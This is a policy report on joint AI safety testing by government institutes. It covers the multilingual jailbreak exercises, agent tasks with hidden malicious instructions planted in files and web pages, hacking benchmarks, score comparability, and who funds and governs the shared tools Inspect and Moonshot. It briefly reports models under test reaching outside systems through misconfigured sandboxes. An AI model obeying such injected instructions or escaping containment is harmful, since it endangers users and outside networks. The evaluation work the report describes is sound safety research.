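If Kenya reran the fraud test on its own machines, its scores could differ from Singapore's even with an identical copy of Moonshot. A difference of two or three points wouldn't matter much. But if one institute finds that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and another finds 60%, a government that can't explain the gap has little reason to rely on either figure.

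The best evidence comes from the Network's three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise in the public record up to October 2026. Neither of the 2025 reports compares identical runs from different institutes, so comparability remains largely untested. But the exercises found many things that can make two scores differ.

### A pilot, then ten languages

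The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and whether it invented details missing from a source text. In its summary of the July 2025 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute quotes a lesson from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

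The February 2025 exercise had one strand on cybersecurity and another on whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand. Testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. About a third of the prompts were jailbreak attempts, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime.

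Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. People at the institutes who knew the language then judged the answers themselves, and their judgements overrode the model's in the final results.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

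These comparisons between languages are rougher than they look, because the prompts were not quite the same test in each language. Canada's institute translated only 248 prompts into Farsi and 148 into Cantonese, and neither set included the jailbreaks. An average over all prompts would therefore flatter both languages. (Vij and colleagues left some incomplete languages out of the headline figures.)

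Even a careful translation can change the meaning of a test prompt. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much less criminal. Another Malay prompt turned "Hello" into "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word. Laws also differ between countries. The Canadian annotator objected to a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

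### Two institutes that ran the test again

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, using Singapore's settings but slightly different computing environments. This was the closest either 2025 report came to a comparison between institutes, but Vij and colleagues don't present the results side by side.

Japan's part of the report gives some figures that seem to come from its own runs. One model resisted about 36% of the Japanese jailbreaks (63.7% succeeded). In Singapore's runs, at least one model resisted only about 50% of the jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. If Singapore's figure for Japanese was about 50%, the two institutes' results differed by 14 points on the same 251 prompts, which is more than chance would usually produce. But Japan scored the responses automatically, while Singapore's published figures are based on human judgement, so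 the gap may come from the scoring and not from the computers used.

Before the main test, the organisers ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice. They judged the runs "sufficiently consistent" and used one run per language for the results, but they didn't publish the differences between runs.

Anyone repeating the exercise would also struggle to identify one of the models. Vij and colleagues call it Mistral Large but give the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters. The open-weight versions of Mistral Large available at the time had 123 billion. Recording the model's exact version, as the Network later advised, would have prevented this confusion.

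### Agents in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise moved from chatbots to agents. One strand, led by Singapore, tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents had simulated tools, such as an email account or a bank transfer, which returned plausible results but had no real-world effect.

In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle badly. In one, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

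Singapore ran each combination of model and language once on Moonshot. According to Seah and colleagues, the larger, closed model (Model A) passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller, open-weight model (Model B) passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. English was the safer language for Model A but not for Model B.

This kind of pass rate reflects both a model's safety and its competence. Canada's annotators found that Model B was eight points safer in Farsi than in English on the leak tasks. They think this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. In Telugu, the agent carried out only part of the harmful request in 36% of Model A's fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English.

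Agent tests are also harder to translate than chat tests. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the lookup fails. In some Hindi and Telugu tasks, the agent converted a name back into English letters and couldn't find a match. Translators also adapted tasks to local life. The Hindi versions of Kenya's tasks mention Airtel Money, an Indian payment service, instead of Kenya's M-Pesa. This makes the tasks more realistic for Hindi speakers, but testers in Nairobi and Delhi would be running slightly different tests.

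### Scoring the same answers differently

The annotators' reports give different figures for what should be the same English results. Singapore ran the English tasks, and several other institutes compared its results with those in their own languages. For Model A's overall pass rate in English, Canada reports 57.1%, South Korea 59.5% and France 60%.

The gap is wider on small groups of tasks. On the 25 innocent but risky tasks in English, Japan gives Model B a pass rate of 28% (seven tasks) and Australia gives it 12% (three tasks). Both report the same rates on openly malicious tasks (44% on fraud and 10% on leaks), so they were evidently describing the same model. Australia attributes the 12% mainly to tools that failed or runs that stopped midway. Japan may have judged these failures more leniently, or the two institutes may have used annotations from different stages of the checking.

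In the February exercise, South Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly, and reviewers occasionally changed their own verdicts on a second reading. Vij and colleagues also looked at cases where an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts. More than 80% of these differences came from what the model had written, which is reassuring, but up to a fifth came from the people judging.

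### Judge models by language

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so institutes would like to use judge models instead. Both 2025 exercises measured how often judge models disagreed with the annotators, and the table gives the rate for each language. Where July has two figures, the first is for fraud tasks and the second is for leaks of sensitive information.

| Language | February 2025 | July 2025, Model C | July 2025, Model D |
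|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% or less | 12%, 20% | 16%, 34% |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Not tested | Not tested |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| French | 8.3% | 10%, 20% | 14%, 34% |
| Hindi | Not tested | 27%, 25% | 44%, 52% |
| Japanese | 18.9% | No rate given | No rate given |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30%, 45% | 38%, 45% |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9%, 25% | 16%, 28% |
| Malay | 5% or less | Not tested | Not tested |
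| Mandarin | 10.6% | 34%, 52% | 45%, 65% |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |

The February and July columns are not directly comparable, because the tasks and judge models changed. Still, a judge that does well on chat answers may do badly on agents. In Kiswahili, disagreement was 5% or less in February and about 40% in July, when the judges had to follow a series of tool calls and decide whether the agent had done something harmful along the way.

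In most languages the judge models were more lenient than people. In February, the most common problem was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. The judge often gave the model credit for the warning. It could also miss an obvious leak. In one French test, the prompt told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge scored this as keeping the secret.

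A low disagreement rate can hide a serious weakness. Japan's institute published a full breakdown of 800 answers to one set of Japanese prompts, 400 from each of two models. The judge and the humans disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in 59 cases, or 7%. In all 59, the judge accepted an answer that the humans had found unacceptable. The humans found only 111 unacceptable answers in total, so the judge missed more than half of them. The overall disagreement rate was low only because most answers were acceptable.

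The disagreement rates depend on what counts as disagreement. France's part of the February report says that the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and disagreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 8%. The 8.3% in the table may therefore reflect disagreement on both questions.

In July, Seah and colleagues reported disagreement rates across languages of 15% to 36% for Model C and 23% to 41% for Model D. Australia's Mandarin figures are well outside those ranges, even though both institutes started from the same logs and used the same judge. The overall calculation in July left out cases that humans had marked as impossible to assess, often because a tool had failed, whereas Australia says that such cases raised its rates.

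If Kenya and Singapore both used Model C to score Kiswahili answers, their results would probably be close and would probably contain the same errors. A shared judge makes it easier to compare two institutes' results in one language, but it doesn't make Kiswahili scores comparable with English ones unless people have checked the judge in both languages.

### Three institutes and one hacking test

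The other strand of the July exercise, on cybersecurity, is the best published example of several governments running shared tools. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, on capture-the-flag puzzles. They used Inspect and the same code to connect the models to it. One benchmark was Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks. They used a version written by the US government's testing centre, although the United States didn't take part in the exercise. The other benchmark was Intercode, which has 79 easier tasks.

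As a shared baseline, all the institutes set the temperature to 0.7, gave the agent ten attempts at each task and allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The agent could run Linux shell (Bash) commands and Python programs. Each institute then changed different settings while keeping the rest fixed. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any setting did. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. If one institute measured "hacking ability" with Intercode and another with Cybench, they could report very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

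#### Temperature

As the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more distinct commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F's success rate hardly changed.

However, Seah and colleagues swap the models in their list of key findings, where they say that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected. The UK institute's summary contains the same reversal. The detailed analysis is more believable because it gives the figures and a plausible explanation. Someone who relied only on the summary to set up a test would avoid high temperatures for the wrong model.

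The explanation lies in two other settings that limit a model's choice of the next token. *Top-k* restricts it to the *k* most likely tokens. *Top-p* restricts it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Model F had a top-k of 64 and a top-p of 0.95, so it couldn't choose very unlikely tokens even at a high temperature, while Model E had no such limits. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 but run quite different tests if one left top-p and top-k at the provider's defaults.

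In the strand on fraud and leaks, South Korea tested Model A at eleven temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference in its safety. The effect of temperature evidently depends on the model, the task or both, so an institute that finds a setting has no effect in one test can't assume the same for the next.

#### Tokens

Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. The testers doubled the limit in case it was too low, but Model E solved almost no more tasks. It was repeating itself rather than making progress. Model F tended to stop early and reached the limit on only 19% of the tasks it failed.

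Seah and colleagues estimated the effect of smaller token budgets by rechecking the finished runs and counting only the successes the agent had achieved within the smaller budget. Both models had achieved nearly all of their successes before one million tokens. An institute with half the money could have run these tests at one million tokens and reported much the same scores. Testing with the same budget might lead an institute to badly underestimate a stronger model that makes good use of more time, and they recommend checking for this before each test.

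#### Prompts and tools

The testers tried two alternative prompts that told the agent to reason more explicitly. On Intercode, both lowered Model E's average from 67.5% to about 62%. One lowered Model F's average from 56.5% to 50.8%, and the other barely changed it.

In the report, two groups of analysts drew different conclusions from the same logs about whether these drops were real. The main statistical model, which covered all the variations together, showed no significant effect of the prompt. The team that studied the prompts separately concluded that structured prompts reduced performance.

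Removing the Python or Bash tools also had only a small effect on the number of tasks solved, though Model E had more trouble without Bash. Both programs were still installed, and the agents soon began starting one from inside the other. But without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, and Model F used 120 times as many. Under a tight token limit, they could have solved far fewer tasks without the tool, so the effect of one setting may depend on another.

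#### Faults in the test environment

The transcripts showed that many failures were partly the testers' fault. In about half of the Intercode runs scanned by a language model, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. The scan also flagged internet access problems in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks.

Errors in the test setup caused failures in two tasks. Task 7 required the agent to download a file, but its virtual machine couldn't find the website, and both models failed all ten attempts. The testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. In Task 79, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

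A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough, since a word like "timeout" can also appear when the agent's own program is slow. Some of the affected tasks could still be solved another way. If stronger models find these alternatives more easily, the faults will exaggerate the difference between strong and weak models.

These faults affect comparisons between countries in different ways. Every institute that uses the same copy of Task 79 gets the same wrong file name, so their scores will be too low by a similar amount and will agree. Task 7 needs internet access, which depends on each institute's network and security rules. The task might be impossible in London and easy in Canberra, and the final score would not show this.

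#### Luck

On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others with the same settings. The same happened with Model E on 39 tasks. An institute that tried each task only once would probably get a different list of solved tasks each time it ran the test.

With so many tasks solved on some attempts and failed on others, scores depend heavily on whether the institutes use an average or pass@10. A task that Model F solved once in ten attempts counts as a tenth of a success in the average but as a full success under pass@10, so the institutes would need to agree on one measure before comparing results.

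Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In theory, it should keep falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, so going from five to ten should still cut it by about 30%. Whether that is worth running twice as many attempts depends on how small a difference the institutes need to detect.

### How big a difference has to be

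In an invented example, two institutes test a model that can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind. Each institute runs the model once on each of 79 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/79), or about 5.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 7.8 points. If the scores differ only by chance, the difference will be within 1.96 times that figure, or about 15 points, in 95% of cases. Scores of 60% and 48% would therefore not be good evidence of any difference beyond chance.

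This calculation assumes that each institute has drawn its own 79 tasks. If both run the same tasks, neither has an easier set, so chance can produce a difference only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. Suppose the model always solves 27 of the tasks, never solves 12, and solves the other 40 half the time. Its average is still about 60%, and the number of tasks it sometimes solves is close to what the July testers found.

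With one attempt at each task, the standard error is now √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5)/79, or 4.0 points, and the institutes' scores have to differ by about 11 points. With ten attempts, the standard error falls by a factor of √10, and the required difference falls to about 3.5 points.

| | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute has its own 79 tasks | 15 points | 11 points |
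| Both institutes run the same 79 tasks | 11 points | 3.5 points |

Repeated attempts help much less when the institutes use different tasks, because more attempts can't make up for an unlucky choice of tasks. Institutes that keep their test items secret even from each other have this problem, and would need about ten times as many tasks to detect a difference of 3.5 points.

Real data also show the advantage of using the same tasks. In the July exercise, South Korea's annotators compared the verdicts on 239 English answers with those on the same tasks in Korean. The agents passed 62 tasks in both languages and failed 118 in both, so those 180 tasks don't show whether the agents are safer in one language. Of the other 59, the agents passed 50 only in English and 9 only in Korean. If they were equally safe in both languages, the split should have been close to even, and 50 to 9 is very unlikely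 to be due to chance.

The table also helps with the disputed prompts. Model F's score fell by 5.7 points on the same tasks, with ten attempts at each. That drop would count as a real difference in the invented case, so the analysts who studied the prompts separately were probably right about Model F.

Statistical tests can show that two institutes' results differ, but not why. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the results are comparable, because a small test can miss a real difference. To show that their results are comparable, the institutes would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, perhaps five points, and then show that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within that limit.

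### The experiment that would test it

The Network may already have the data for a first comparison between countries. Seah and colleagues say that the institutes ran baseline evaluations to make sure their set-ups were consistent. If the British, European and Australian testers each ran all 79 Intercode tasks ten times, they could compare their scores now and detect a difference of about four points. But Seah and colleagues publish only combined results.

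The missing comparison also matters for the published findings. If one institute ran the high temperatures and another the low ones, a difference between their computers could look like an effect of temperature. Baseline results from each institute would show whether this is a serious problem.

A proper experiment would begin with one institute running the same test twice to measure how much its own results vary. Then at least three institutes would each run an identical test on their own hardware. National measurement laboratories do something similar when they take turns measuring the same object. The model should be open-weight so that every institute can use the same file. The institutes would also need the same versions of Inspect and the tasks, the same sandbox and the same settings, including top-p and top-k. With 79 tasks and ten attempts at each, three institutes would make 2,370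 attempts, which is well within what they managed in July.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are a good starting point because a program can check the answer. For tests that need a judge model or human annotators, each institute should also score the others' logs without seeing the scores they gave. If Singapore and Kenya score the same logs differently, the problem is in the scoring. If they score the logs the same way but their own runs still produce different scores, the problem is in how they ran the test.

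In a further round, the institutes would receive the same model and tasks but choose their own prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts, as they do when they work separately. Comparing this round with the identical runs would show how much of the agreement came from sharing software and how much from sharing settings. The institutes could also run one of the simpler question-and-answer tests on both Inspect and Moonshot. To check whether a provider serves them all the same system, they could test a closed model through its API on the same day.

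In the July results, changes to the prompt, the tools and the token limit had fairly small effects, which gives some grounds for optimism about comparability. But both models were weak at hacking and solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. The stronger models that governments worry about may depend more on good tools and high token limits.

Making results comparable also conflicts with finding out what a model can do. Seah and colleagues advise testers to try several settings on a few tasks and choose the best for each model. This is good elicitation, but three institutes that follow the advice separately will probably end up with three different set-ups. They could avoid the conflict by publishing two scores for each model, one with settings they all share and one with the best settings each institute found.

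## Who pays for, maintains and secures a shared tool?

Three institutes can run the same version of Inspect only if somebody keeps it working as models, cloud services and other software change. The UK AI Security Institute and a small American non-profit do most of this work. Singapore maintains Moonshot through a foundation that its media regulator owns. Other governments can use both tools for free but have little formal say in decisions about them.

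### Who controls Inspect

The British government keeps Inspect's code in its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The account name still has the initials of a ministry that the government broke up in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute names Meridian Labs as joint developer in the manual. JJ Allaire led the work on Inspect while employed by the institute, then co-founded Meridian in 2025, according to the Wikipedia biography *Joseph J. Allaire*. He is also a visiting researcher at the US government's testing centre.

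A June 2026 copy of UK AISI's *inspect_ai* page shows Inspect still in the government's GitHub account, although Anthropic, when it gave Petri to Meridian, described Inspect as one of the tools already there. Meridian Labs' *inspect_scout* page shows that Inspect Scout, the log reader, is in Meridian's own account. This matters because the owner of a GitHub account decides who can approve changes to its code.

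A programmer who wants to change Inspect submits a *pull request*, a proposed edit that somebody with permission has to accept. According to the *inspect-ai* page on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, 155 accounts had submitted 1,613 pull requests by late summer 2025. Three accounts had submitted 1,000 of these, or 62%, and two of the three carry Allaire's name. This count gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new sandbox, and the shares may have changed since. Even so, Inspect would probably have struggled if two or three people had left.

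Ecosyste.ms also checks projects for certain standard files. In September 2025, it listed no files for Inspect that described the project's governance, named the people who must approve changes to each part, or explained how to report a security flaw. The institute may have internal rules on all of this, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on Inspect would have to ask the institute about them.

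The developers release new versions through an automated workflow that uploads them to the Python Package Index (PyPI). Two people were listed as the package's maintainers in 2025. PyPI's *JJ Allaire* page lists 15 projects under Allaire's account, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and several of Meridian's tools. An attacker who took over such an account might be able to send a malicious version to everyone who updates. The damage could be serious because Inspect runs outside the sandbox, where it can reach the tester's API keys and private test items. Institutes can protect themselves by staying on a version they have checked, but then they have to watch for security fixes they are missing.

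### Who pays for Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports £66 million in funding per financial year and "long-term resourcing commitments". That sum covers all of its work, of which Inspect is a small part. When AISI released the Engineering Playbook, it promised to keep updating it but did not give a budget or say for how long.

The finances of Inspect Evals are better documented. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), the institute funded development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded the coordination of volunteers. In its September 2025 appeal on Manifund, Arcadia Impact said it expected £53,000 from the institute for the next three months. It had asked for enough to double its staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3, but could afford only 1.2 because of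 budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT in the price.

Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to handle most bug reports and pull requests on schedule, but expected to have fewer than 45. Donors on the site supplied the missing $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

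The contract, at £53,000 a quarter, was worth about 0.3% of the institute's annual funding. The institute could presumably have found the missing £37,000, so its failure to do so reflects its priorities more than a lack of money. Users in other governments had no obvious way to influence those priorities, and private donors covered the shortfall.

Inspect Evals has clear public rules for changes. Under its *Technical Contribution Guide*, a contributor who wants to fix a bug opens a public report, adds tests and tries the evaluation on a few items. A language model reviews the change first, followed by human reviewers. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a human has to review and test it before submission.

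### Who controls Moonshot

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary wholly owned by IMDA, the media regulator, according to its *About the Foundation*. When the foundation launched, TechNode Global reported that seven "premier members" would guide its strategy and the development of AI Verify: IMDA itself, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, which belongs to the state investment company Temasek. Amazon Web Services and Dell had joined them by the time Moonshot appeared, TechNode Global later reported. Resaro, a company that sells independent testing of AI systems, has also joined.

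Several of these companies sell AI models or applications that Moonshot's users might test. They know a lot about testing, and there is no evidence that they have weakened any tests, but a government choosing a tool for regulation would want to know who can block a benchmark that makes their products look bad.

Two-thirds of the representatives appointed by premier members can amend the AI Verify Foundation's *Membership Charter*. If each of the original seven members had one representative, five votes would have been enough, so the six companies could have outvoted the regulator, IMDA. IMDA probably still has final control, because it is the foundation's sole owner and a sole owner can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. The charter also leaves the Governing Committee to form a technical committee "at an appropriate time". Moonshot's owner is therefore closer to a government agency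 with corporate advisers than to an independent foundation.

### What a change of government can do

The American institute co-led the first joint exercise in November 2024, gave input to the second in February 2025 and missed the third in July. Donald Trump had returned to office in January, and in June his administration renamed the institute and shifted its focus towards standards, national security and American competitiveness.

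The public record gives those dates but not the reason for the absence. The new mandate is a plausible explanation, but the institute's role had already shrunk before the renaming, and a staff shortage could have had the same effect. The centre still contributed to shared tools and worked with Britain. Two of its staff sent detailed feedback to Inspect Evals that September, and in 2026 the centre published its study of Kimi K3 with the British institute.

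The July testers also ran the American version of Cybench without any Americans taking part. A government can withdraw its staff and money from a shared project at short notice, but other countries can keep using the code it has published.

The same would be true if a future British government lost interest in Inspect. Users could legally keep and change their copies. But AI companies would alter their interfaces within months, and somebody would have to update Inspect to match. The few people who wrote most of it are best able to do so. Meridian could probably keep updating it if it had the money, which is a good reason for Britain to share the work with an organisation outside the government.

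### A catalogue that one government paid for

Cybersecurity has a better-tested example of a worldwide service funded by one government. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a vendor in Japan and a hospital in France can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the program under contract to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. NIST's separate National Vulnerability Database adds details such as each flaw's severity.

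The NIST database ran into trouble first, in February 2024, when NIST sharply cut back its analysis of new entries and thousands piled up without the usual details. NIST hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September but missed that date. The website stayed online throughout, which shows that a service can fail its users badly without shutting down.

The CVE Program came closer to stopping completely. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the program's funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension lasted 11 months, to March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA did not answer questions about what would happen after that.

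Others began preparing for an American withdrawal. Members of the programme's board set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to protect the programme's stability and independence, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). Some private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers. The European Union launched its own database through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* treats the European database as a response to the crisis, although a 2022 EU law had already called for one.

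By March 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and the immediate danger had passed. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who say the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted in a copy of the article on longform.social. But even board members reportedly could not see the new contract's details, so they had to rely on the agency's assurances about how secure it was.

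The American government both caused and ended the emergency. Nobody else had time to build a replacement, and one with its own numbers would have damaged the shared numbering that people valued.

Inspect's users are in a stronger position than the CVE Program's because they can copy the whole tool, while the CVE Program needs someone to keep coordinating new numbers. Inspect would also cost far less to rescue, but that low cost means an official could cut a contract like the one for Inspect Evals without causing the alarm that saved the CVE Program.

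### When everyone has the same bug

When institutes share a tool, a mistake in it can affect all of them. Inspect's *Changelog* records a change to how four built-in scorers ignore capitalization, including `includes()`, which scored the flag hunt. The new method, `casefold()`, treats the German words "STRASSE" and "Straße" as identical, whereas Python's ordinary lowercase conversion does not. If the scorers had previously used the ordinary method, some German answers that had been marked wrong would have been marked right after testers updated, and nobody testing in English would have noticed.

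The software an evaluation depends on can change too. The Inspect Evals team reported that version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face package had broken some evaluations, and warned that evaluations can "start working differently, without being noticed".

Such errors can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes one in a scorer for multiple-choice answers. The researchers' main program checked that each letter it extracted was a real option, such as A or B. A second scorer, which they wrote later and more hastily, lacked that check and produced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking of the systems they were comparing. In a separate test of social bias, the data stored the answer options separately from the questions, so a program that sent only the questions would never have offered the models the answer "unknown". No model ever chose that answer, which looked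 at first like a dramatic increase in bias.

*Position* (2026) describes an even simpler mistake in its own 3,700-line program for testing AI agents on research tasks. The same result had different meanings in two parts of the program, which were written in different programming languages, and the program recorded every failed script as a success.

Those bugs were in code that one team had written for itself. In a shared framework, they would have affected every institute, but more people could have found them. If each user has a 2% chance of noticing a bug in any month, a team working alone will take about four years on average to notice it. With 100 users checking independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will notice it in the first month. If users check less carefully because they trust the tool, and each has only a 0.2% chance of noticing the bug in a month, the chance that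 at least one of the 100 will notice it in the first month drops to 18%.

Before adding a benchmark, the Inspect Evals team used to run it on leading models and compare the results with those from the original version. The team had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues write that such differences were fairly common, because benchmark authors often don't report settings such as the temperature. To save money, contributors often tested only 10–20% of the items or stopped after spending $100.

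A small sample makes this check unreliable. If a model can solve half the items in a 500-item benchmark, a random 10% sample contains 50 items and its score has a standard error of about seven points. Even a perfect copy would then miss the original score by more than five points nearly half the time, and a five-point error in the copy could just as easily go unnoticed. The check is good at finding large errors like the one in the multiple-choice scorer.

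Contributors to Inspect Evals who fix a bug must raise the evaluation's version number if the fix could affect results. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* includes the example of correcting how StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, chooses its judge model. Scores from before and after that fix may not be comparable, and readers can tell from the new version number that they need to check.

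The fix does not correct scores that institutes have already published. The institutes have to work out which reports relied on the faulty version and rerun those tests, if the model is still available. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of Inspect Evals at one fixed version, warns that rerunning the code may not be enough. The original conclusion may also have depended on unwritten rules, such as how the testers counted missing results. The maintainers of a shared tool could help by listing the affected versions in a recall notice and saying whether the bug made models look safer or more dangerous than they were.

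### Who answers for the sandbox?

In 2026, AI models under test reached real outside systems through misconfigured evaluations. When many institutes use the same published sandbox design, it is unclear who should prevent such incidents and who should be responsible for any damage.

The licences put most of the responsibility on the user. Inspect's MIT licence provides the software without warranty and disclaims liability. The AI Verify Foundation's charter, in a clause mainly about intellectual property, gives members the rights and liabilities they create by using its code. But these terms bind only the people who accept them. If a model broke into the network of a hospital that hadn't, the hospital could still try to claim against the institute, the sandbox's designers or both.

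It makes sense to divide responsibility for an escape according to who could have prevented it. The institute running a test knows which networks its machines can reach and which passwords are stored on them, while the designers in London do not. Before each run, the institute should try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. If it leaves the internet connection open by mistake, it is mainly at fault.

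The designers should be responsible for design flaws and default settings, since one unsafe default could expose every institute that relies on it. They also know how much work it takes to run the sandbox safely. The UK AI Security Institute describes the Isolate layer of its Playbook as "matching containment to the risk of the work", so users have to estimate the risk. A new institute with three engineers can install the sandbox in a day but still be unable to judge whether a given model could break out of it.

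It is also hard to warn users about a flaw. Anyone can download Inspect without registering, so the British institute has no complete list of users to contact. It would have to rely on a public notice, probably with a CVE number, so the safety of AI testing depends a little on the American catalogue too. People who find a flaw also need a private way to report it before attackers learn of it. The June 2026 copy of Inspect's GitHub page lists guidance for contributors but no security policy, which would take an afternoon to add.

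The Network could do the rest fairly cheaply. Each member could name someone to receive urgent warnings and promise to tell the others within a day or two if a model escapes. An institute will be reluctant to admit an embarrassing failure, but others using the same design may have the same failure within hours.

### Three ways to own a tool

The government that owns each tool could keep it, hand it to an independent foundation, or share ownership with other governments through a jointly funded body.

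| Owner | Money | Control | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Potentially generous, but one budget decision can end it | The owner decides; others can persuade or copy the code | Fast |
| Independent foundation | Grants, donations, fees or contracts, often short-term | A board, which may include companies or donors | Fast if the staff can decide |
| Jointly funded body | Shared, so one withdrawal does less harm | Member governments vote | Slow, unless members delegate technical decisions |

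Britain has shown that one government can build a shared tool well by hiring good engineers, letting them work quickly and giving the result away. The arrangement works as long as other countries want roughly what Britain wants and British ministers keep funding it.

A foundation can be more independent of any one government, just as Petri became more independent of any one AI company when it moved to Meridian. But foundations often depend on donors instead. IOI (Invest in Open Infrastructure), which studies the funding of shared research tools, looked at 41 open collections of scientific data and found that 94% reported grants and donations as their main source of income. The sample may overstate the problem because IOI was already tracing grants, but Inspect Evals had the same experience on a small scale. A foundation that tests AI models also has to decide whether to accept money from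 the companies that make them.

Governments have pooled money for AI safety before. The British institute's Alignment Project, which pays for research into making AI systems behave as intended, has funded 60 projects and raised £27 million from a coalition of partners, according to UK AISI. Sharing the cost of maintenance, such as keeping Inspect compatible with other people's software, is harder because, unlike a research grant, maintenance has no end date or result that partners can announce.

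The amounts are small for a government. Arcadia estimated that £90,000 would cover three full-time people on Inspect Evals for three months. That is £360,000 a year, or £36,000 for each of the Network's ten members. Inspect itself would cost more, but Canada is spending $50 million to expand its own institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

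Agreeing on control would be harder. A treaty would bind members most firmly but could take years to negotiate and ratify, while a memorandum would be quicker to sign but easier to abandon. Ten governments also could not approve every change to a tool like Inspect, whose developers released 21 versions in ten weeks in the summer of 2025. A joint body would have to leave nearly all of those decisions to engineers and vote only on budgets, senior appointments and changes that would prevent new scores from being compared with old ones.

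A mixture is probably the most practical choice. Britain and Meridian could continue the daily work, and other members of the Network could pay fixed shares for several years and get a vote on the larger decisions. At least two organisations in different countries should be able to approve changes and publish releases. If Britain then withdrew, the others would have to replace its funding, but they would still have people who know the code and are allowed to change it.

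## What public standards bodies have shared, and how

Governments have shared the cost and control of measuring equipment since 1875, when 17 states signed the Metre Convention and set up the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, which its members still fund jointly. NIST has spent decades on two kinds of work that more closely resemble AI testing. It publishes encryption standards and ways to check that a program follows them, and it runs face recognition software from around the world on photographs that the developers never see. All three systems work, but each has had failures that the Network could learn from.

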